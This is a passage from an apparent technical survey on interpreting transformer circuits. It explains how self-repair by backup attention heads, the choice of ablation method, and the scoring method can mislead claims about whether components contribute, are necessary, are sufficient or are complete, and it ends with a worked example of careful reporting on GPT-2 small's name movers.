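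The name movers and the backups that resemble them can be described as carrying out the same algorithm, which is to attend to the name that isn't repeated and copy it. Head 11.2 is harder to include, because it favours the wrong name in the intact model but supports the right one after the knockout. All eight backups fit the description after the knockout if it requires only that a head raise the right name relative to the wrong one, but not all of them do if it also specifies where each head attends. Sun and Toneva found that defining algorithms without reference to any level of description leads to pathological results, so they define sameness relative to a chosen level. Whether the backups carry out the same algorithm as the name movers therefore depends on the level we choose.

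## What an ablation result supports when backups exist

Papers on circuits use ablations to support several kinds of claims, and each kind needs its own experiment. Redundancy can mislead researchers about every kind of claim.

| Claim | Basic experiment | How it can mislead | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| This component contributes | Ablate it and measure the drop | Later components make up the loss | Report the direct effect beside the total effect |
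| It is necessary | Ablate it and see whether the task fails | A backup takes over its function | Remove it together with likely backups |
| This circuit is sufficient | Run the circuit alone | Isolation can activate dormant components | Compare its activations with those in the full model |
| This circuit is all there is | Ablate the same parts of circuit and model | Random choices may never activate the backups | Remove whole classes of primary components |
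| Removing it removes the ability | Complement test | Backups preserve the ability, or general damage hides it | Test varied prompts, other tasks and random removals |

### Contribution and necessity

Total effects greatly understate the direct contributions of the name movers in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues found that the three heads directly contribute an average of 0.84 logits each, but ablating them one at a time lowers the logit difference by an average of only 0.10.

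Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is a less serious problem for finding circuits than it seems, because circuit discovery only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. If one head's effect is 2 logits and a typical head's is 0.01, ablating the first head still shows an effect of 0.6 logits after 70% repair. The argument fails when repair is complete. It is also unreliable for borderline components, because a search may drop a component that the model compensates for well and keep a weaker one that it doesn't.

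Self-repair that overcompensates can reverse the sign of an ablation's total effect. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that supported the correct name from three small Pythia models, the logit difference rose slightly, so those heads would look harmful if judged by total effect alone.

A direct effect can overstate a component's importance if a later component erases most of what the first one wrote. Reporting both the direct and total effects shows the gap between them, and freezing later components helps explain it. For example, a researcher could hold the later heads at their intact outputs in one run and the later MLPs in another, then see which run shows the damage that was missing from the ordinary ablation. Neither step helps with components that act mainly through others, such as the S-inhibition heads. For those, the researcher has to measure the effect on the later head's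 input.

If the model still succeeds without a component, that component was not necessary, even if self-repair explains the success. But this doesn't show that the model can do without the component's function, because a backup may now be performing it. Removing the component and its backups together tests whether the model needs the function.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows how rarely a single edge is necessary. It trains models further so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit. The median share of edges that mattered individually was 0% in IOI circuits from models without this training and 15% in the condensed circuits. Yet cutting all the edges of a condensed circuit at once reduced median accuracy to 52%, compared with 98% after cutting the same number of random edges.

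Random edges are a weak control for a group that researchers chose for its large effect, because a search through enough groups will find some with large effects by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats the entire selection procedure under a null hypothesis in which the labels within each pair are interchangeable, then tests whether the real group's effect is still unusual. If the group passes, the search alone is unlikely to explain its effect, but the group may not be minimal or unique.

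### Zeroing and swapping the same neurons

Whether a component seems to matter can depend on what replaces its output. For example, zeroing a group of 12 neurons in Qwen3 0.6B cut the right answer's lead by 27% on Yavuz's two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz had selected these neurons by their effect under zero ablation, and zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.

The group passed other common checks. Zeroing it cut the lead by 24% on ten new questions. When Yavuz rephrased the original questions, the same subsets of neurons did the most damage when zeroed. One neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect on every question, even with the two options swapped.

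Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions. The lead changed by about 1% at most, even when the other question had a different correct letter. Replacing them with averages over other questions gave the same result. The neurons' activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Zeroing the activations had removed a steady signal that the answer depends on, and Yavuz found no sign that this signal carried information about a particular question.

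Both results are correct. Zeroing shows that the model relies on these neurons being active, while swapping shows that they don't explain why it answered Paris. A researcher might have called them "Paris neurons" after only zeroing them, or irrelevant after only swapping them. The same caution applies to backups, because a later component that responds to zero ablation may be responding to the loss of a constant signal.

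The two methods sometimes agree. In his experiments with two-step questions, Yavuz again selected neurons by their effect under zero ablation, this time in Qwen3 1.7B. Zeroing them reduced the right answer's lead by a median of 131%, enough to put the wrong answer ahead. Inserting their values from a different question reduced it by 137%.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) compared zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement values chosen for each problem on off-by-one addition, a task in which the right answer is one more than the ordinary sum. All three reduced accuracy to 0%, and in every case the model gave the ordinary sum instead. When several replacement methods give the same result, it is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one of them.

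### Unstable faithfulness scores

The same problem affects tests of whole circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the model into parts
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in their place
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
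- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The IOI circuit's score depended heavily on these choices. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% after mean-ablating nodes at specific token positions. Ablating edges gave much higher scores, while resampling and ablating every position gave lower ones. Across combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The test closest to the circuit as proposed, which ablated edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning the isolated circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did.

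The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found wide variation between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore combine prompts where the circuit's logit difference is far above the model's with others where it is far below.

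Miller and colleagues used compiled models, whose algorithms are known, to show that the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. One model calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its attention heads uses an edge only to get each token's position. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling preserves them and the circuit can omit the edge, but zero ablation deletes them, so the circuit must then include it. Three search methods based on resampling had seemed to miss part of this model's circuit. Miller and colleagues ran all three on edges and compared the results with the circuit that resampling requires, and each method recovered it perfectly.

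Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if the researcher wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

Later studies confirm this sensitivity to the ablation method in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* ablated edges by inserting activations from a corrupted prompt, then checked some of its circuits with mean ablation. Under mean ablation, circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B fell to an accuracy of 0 on a task about Python documentation, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. The same paper suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of edges ablated, so very small circuits would be the most sensitive because testing them ablates the most edges.

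A higher score can also mean the test was easier. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but that the circuits found with activation patching were unsatisfying. Mean ablation gave much more complete circuits. The paper also lists known objections to mean ablation, including that it can put the model in unnatural states and remove variation the model needs.

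Conclusions about mechanisms sometimes hold across ablation methods even when the scores change. Makou and colleagues repeated their transfer test on the copying task with three kinds of ablation. With resampling, edges found for one word-frequency band raised accuracy on that band by 0.016 to 0.029 more than on others. With mean ablation this advantage was no longer statistically significant, which they take as a sign that resampling had produced it. But in the three largest models the measured advantage was at least twice as large under mean ablation as under resampling, so the loss of significance reflects less certain estimates. With zero ablation the advantage nearly vanished, but the larger models could barely do the task. The main finding, that most of the benefit transfers between bands, held wherever the circuits still worked well enough to measure it.

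### Edge-level and source-level scoring

A circuit's score also depends on which connections the test leaves intact. If $C$ is the set of selected edges, edge-level scoring keeps the clean signal on exactly those edges. Source-level scoring keeps it on every edge whose sender has at least one edge in $C$:

$$\{(u,v) : (u,w) \in C \text{ for some } w\}$$

If a search selects one of the 100 edges leaving a head, edge-level scoring keeps only that edge, while source-level scoring keeps all 100. A circuit that lacks an edge it needs may therefore appear to work under source-level scoring, because another edge from the same head can supply the information.

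This explains the gains of 22 to 85 percentage points that Makou and colleagues found when they used source-level scoring on the edges common to all their conditions. In Pythia 1.4B, accuracy rose from about 12% to 97%. Anyone who saw only the 97% would think the shared edges were almost a full explanation. The inflation applies to these shared edges, which leave out many edges in the complete circuits, so published circuits' scores should not be corrected by subtracting 85 points.

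Leaving more edges intact doesn't always raise a circuit's score. In the IOI tests of Miller and colleagues, ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating nodes, although it removes more connections. Some of the connections that only edge ablation removes probably feed components that work against the answer. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form researchers propose, which means ablating edges if the circuit is a list of edges.

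### Testing whether a circuit is complete

The completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues can support the claim that a circuit contains every component involved in a task, if researchers choose the removed subsets well. Faithfulness can't support that claim. Removing random subsets of the IOI circuit didn't reveal the large disagreements between the circuit and the full model that a greedy search found, so a reasonable minimum is to remove each functional class in full, then search for the most damaging combinations.

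The choice of subset also determines what a good result means. For example, the incompleteness gap that Gong and colleagues measured covers only the removal of the name movers, so even a gap of zero would have supported completeness only for that removal.

When a circuit and the full model behave differently, the ablation may have activated a component that otherwise contributes nothing, so the difference doesn't prove that the circuit omits something used in normal operation. Measuring that component's direct effect in the intact model is a useful check, though it can miss a component that acts through other components.

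A good complement score doesn't establish that a circuit is unique, either. Makou and colleagues removed each of their 75 copying circuits and found that accuracy fell to 0% for 69 of them and to no more than 0.44% for the rest. Yet repeated searches on the same kind of words selected quite different edges, especially in the largest model. Removing any one of many different circuits can destroy the ability if they share enough of the edges that matter.

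### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can put a model in unnatural states that training didn't prepare it for. Some apparent self-repair could therefore be a side effect of the ablation, like the self-repair caused by final normalization.

This objection applies most strongly to zero ablation, but self-repair also appears with resampling, which replaces a component's output with one it produced on other real text. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect this way, and Rushing and Nanda used resampling on ordinary text. These results weaken the objection but don't fully answer it, because inserting a head's output from one passage into the residual stream of another can still create a combination that never occurs naturally.

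Self-repair also appears under partial removal, whereas a breakdown in extreme states should appear mainly under severe damage. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps, the backups' output grew steadily, and Ahmad and colleagues found nearly proportional responses to smaller and larger disturbances. But rescaling by normalization is gradual too, so a gradual response can't rule out every side effect of removal. Most of the growth in the IOI backups' importance remained when normalization was held fixed, which removes the rescaling effect.

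Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, which is the best evidence that these heads have a real ability. This doesn't show that training produced them as insurance against failure. To limit artefacts from ablation, Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing normalization, patching only selected paths or avoiding zero ablation. Such artefacts matter less to someone who plans to delete components permanently, because the model will run in that altered state.

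### Pruning and capability removal

Pruning deletes parts of a model to make it smaller or reduce the compute needed to run it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may help explain why researchers can often delete individual heads with little loss. But heads that score low when ablated separately aren't necessarily safe to delete together. In Ye's small sorting models, removing several such components together did far more damage than would be expected from the separate ablations. Once a primary head is deleted, the model relies on its backup, so each deletion can change which components are safe to delete next. Measuring the remaining components again after each round of deletions would detect these changes.

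A backup can preserve a capability that someone is trying to remove. Even removing the backups may not be enough, since GPT-2 small still usually chose the right name after Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and all eight known backups.

Worse performance on the target task after an ablation doesn't show that the ablation affected only that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Each circuit consisted of the heads and MLP layers that ranked in the top 10% by attribution score on at least half of 1,000 examples.

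For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm. A task's own circuit caused only 0.7 percentage points more damage on average than the other tasks' circuits with one attribution method, and 5.4 points more with a second. The circuits mostly shared the same MLP layers, so removing one damaged abilities in general, which a comparison with random sets alone would not have shown.

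Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific. Ablating a task's own circuit hurt that task far more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. The neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, so deleting them leaves most of the neurons that attribution highlights for any one example, and some of those might preserve the ability. Li and Subramani measured the immediate damage and did not search for backups.

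None of these studies deleted a capability permanently and then checked whether backups or further training restored it. A convincing test would measure the ability on varied prompts, compare the damage with any damage to unrelated tasks, and search again for components that became important after the deletion. It should also include some retraining, because in a 2025 study, fine-tuning on IOI sentences increased the measured self-repair of one name mover. A drop in accuracy straight after the removal supports only the claim that the model currently performs worse on those prompts.

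### Reporting the name-mover result

The measurements of Gong and colleagues can serve as an example of careful reporting. A short account might read:

> We tested GPT-2 small on four samples of 96 IOI prompts, all from one template with the indirect object first. The three name movers directly contribute 2.52 logits to a mean logit difference of 2.57, but zero-ablating all three lowers the difference by only 0.28. Under this ablation, the direct contribution of eight other heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. If we hold those eight heads at their intact outputs, the drop grows by 0.57. Zero-ablating all eleven heads lowers the difference by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the drops from ablating each head alone. With all eleven ablated, the model still chooses the right name on 71% of prompts.

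These results support the claim that the name movers are the largest direct contributors in the intact model, and that part of the model's resistance to losing them depends on the eight backups. Several similar-sounding claims would go too far:

- **"The name movers hardly matter, because removing them costs only 11%."** The total effect is small because later computation compensates. Their direct contribution is nearly as large as the whole logit difference.
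- **"The name movers are necessary for IOI."** The model keeps 89% of its logit difference without them.
- **"The name movers are sufficient."** The experiment never ran them alone, and they depend on earlier heads to detect the repeated name.
- **"The backups restore 89% of the lost contribution."** That figure covers all later computation. The direct contribution of the eight backups grew by 1.11 logits, about half of the 2.24 recovered.
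- **"These eleven heads are the complete copying mechanism."** Half of the logit difference remains after their removal, and heads outside the list also responded to the loss of the name movers.
- **"Removing all eleven removes the ability."** An accuracy of 71% is well above the 50% expected from guessing between two names.
- **"GPT-2 small has a second IOI circuit."** The backups replace the last step and may rely on the same earlier heads as the name movers.

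The account should also present the 1.9 ratio and the 71% accuracy as results for this template and zero ablation only. The earlier knockout by Wang and colleagues used a different protocol and also supports the more general claim that the model largely withstands the loss of its name movers.
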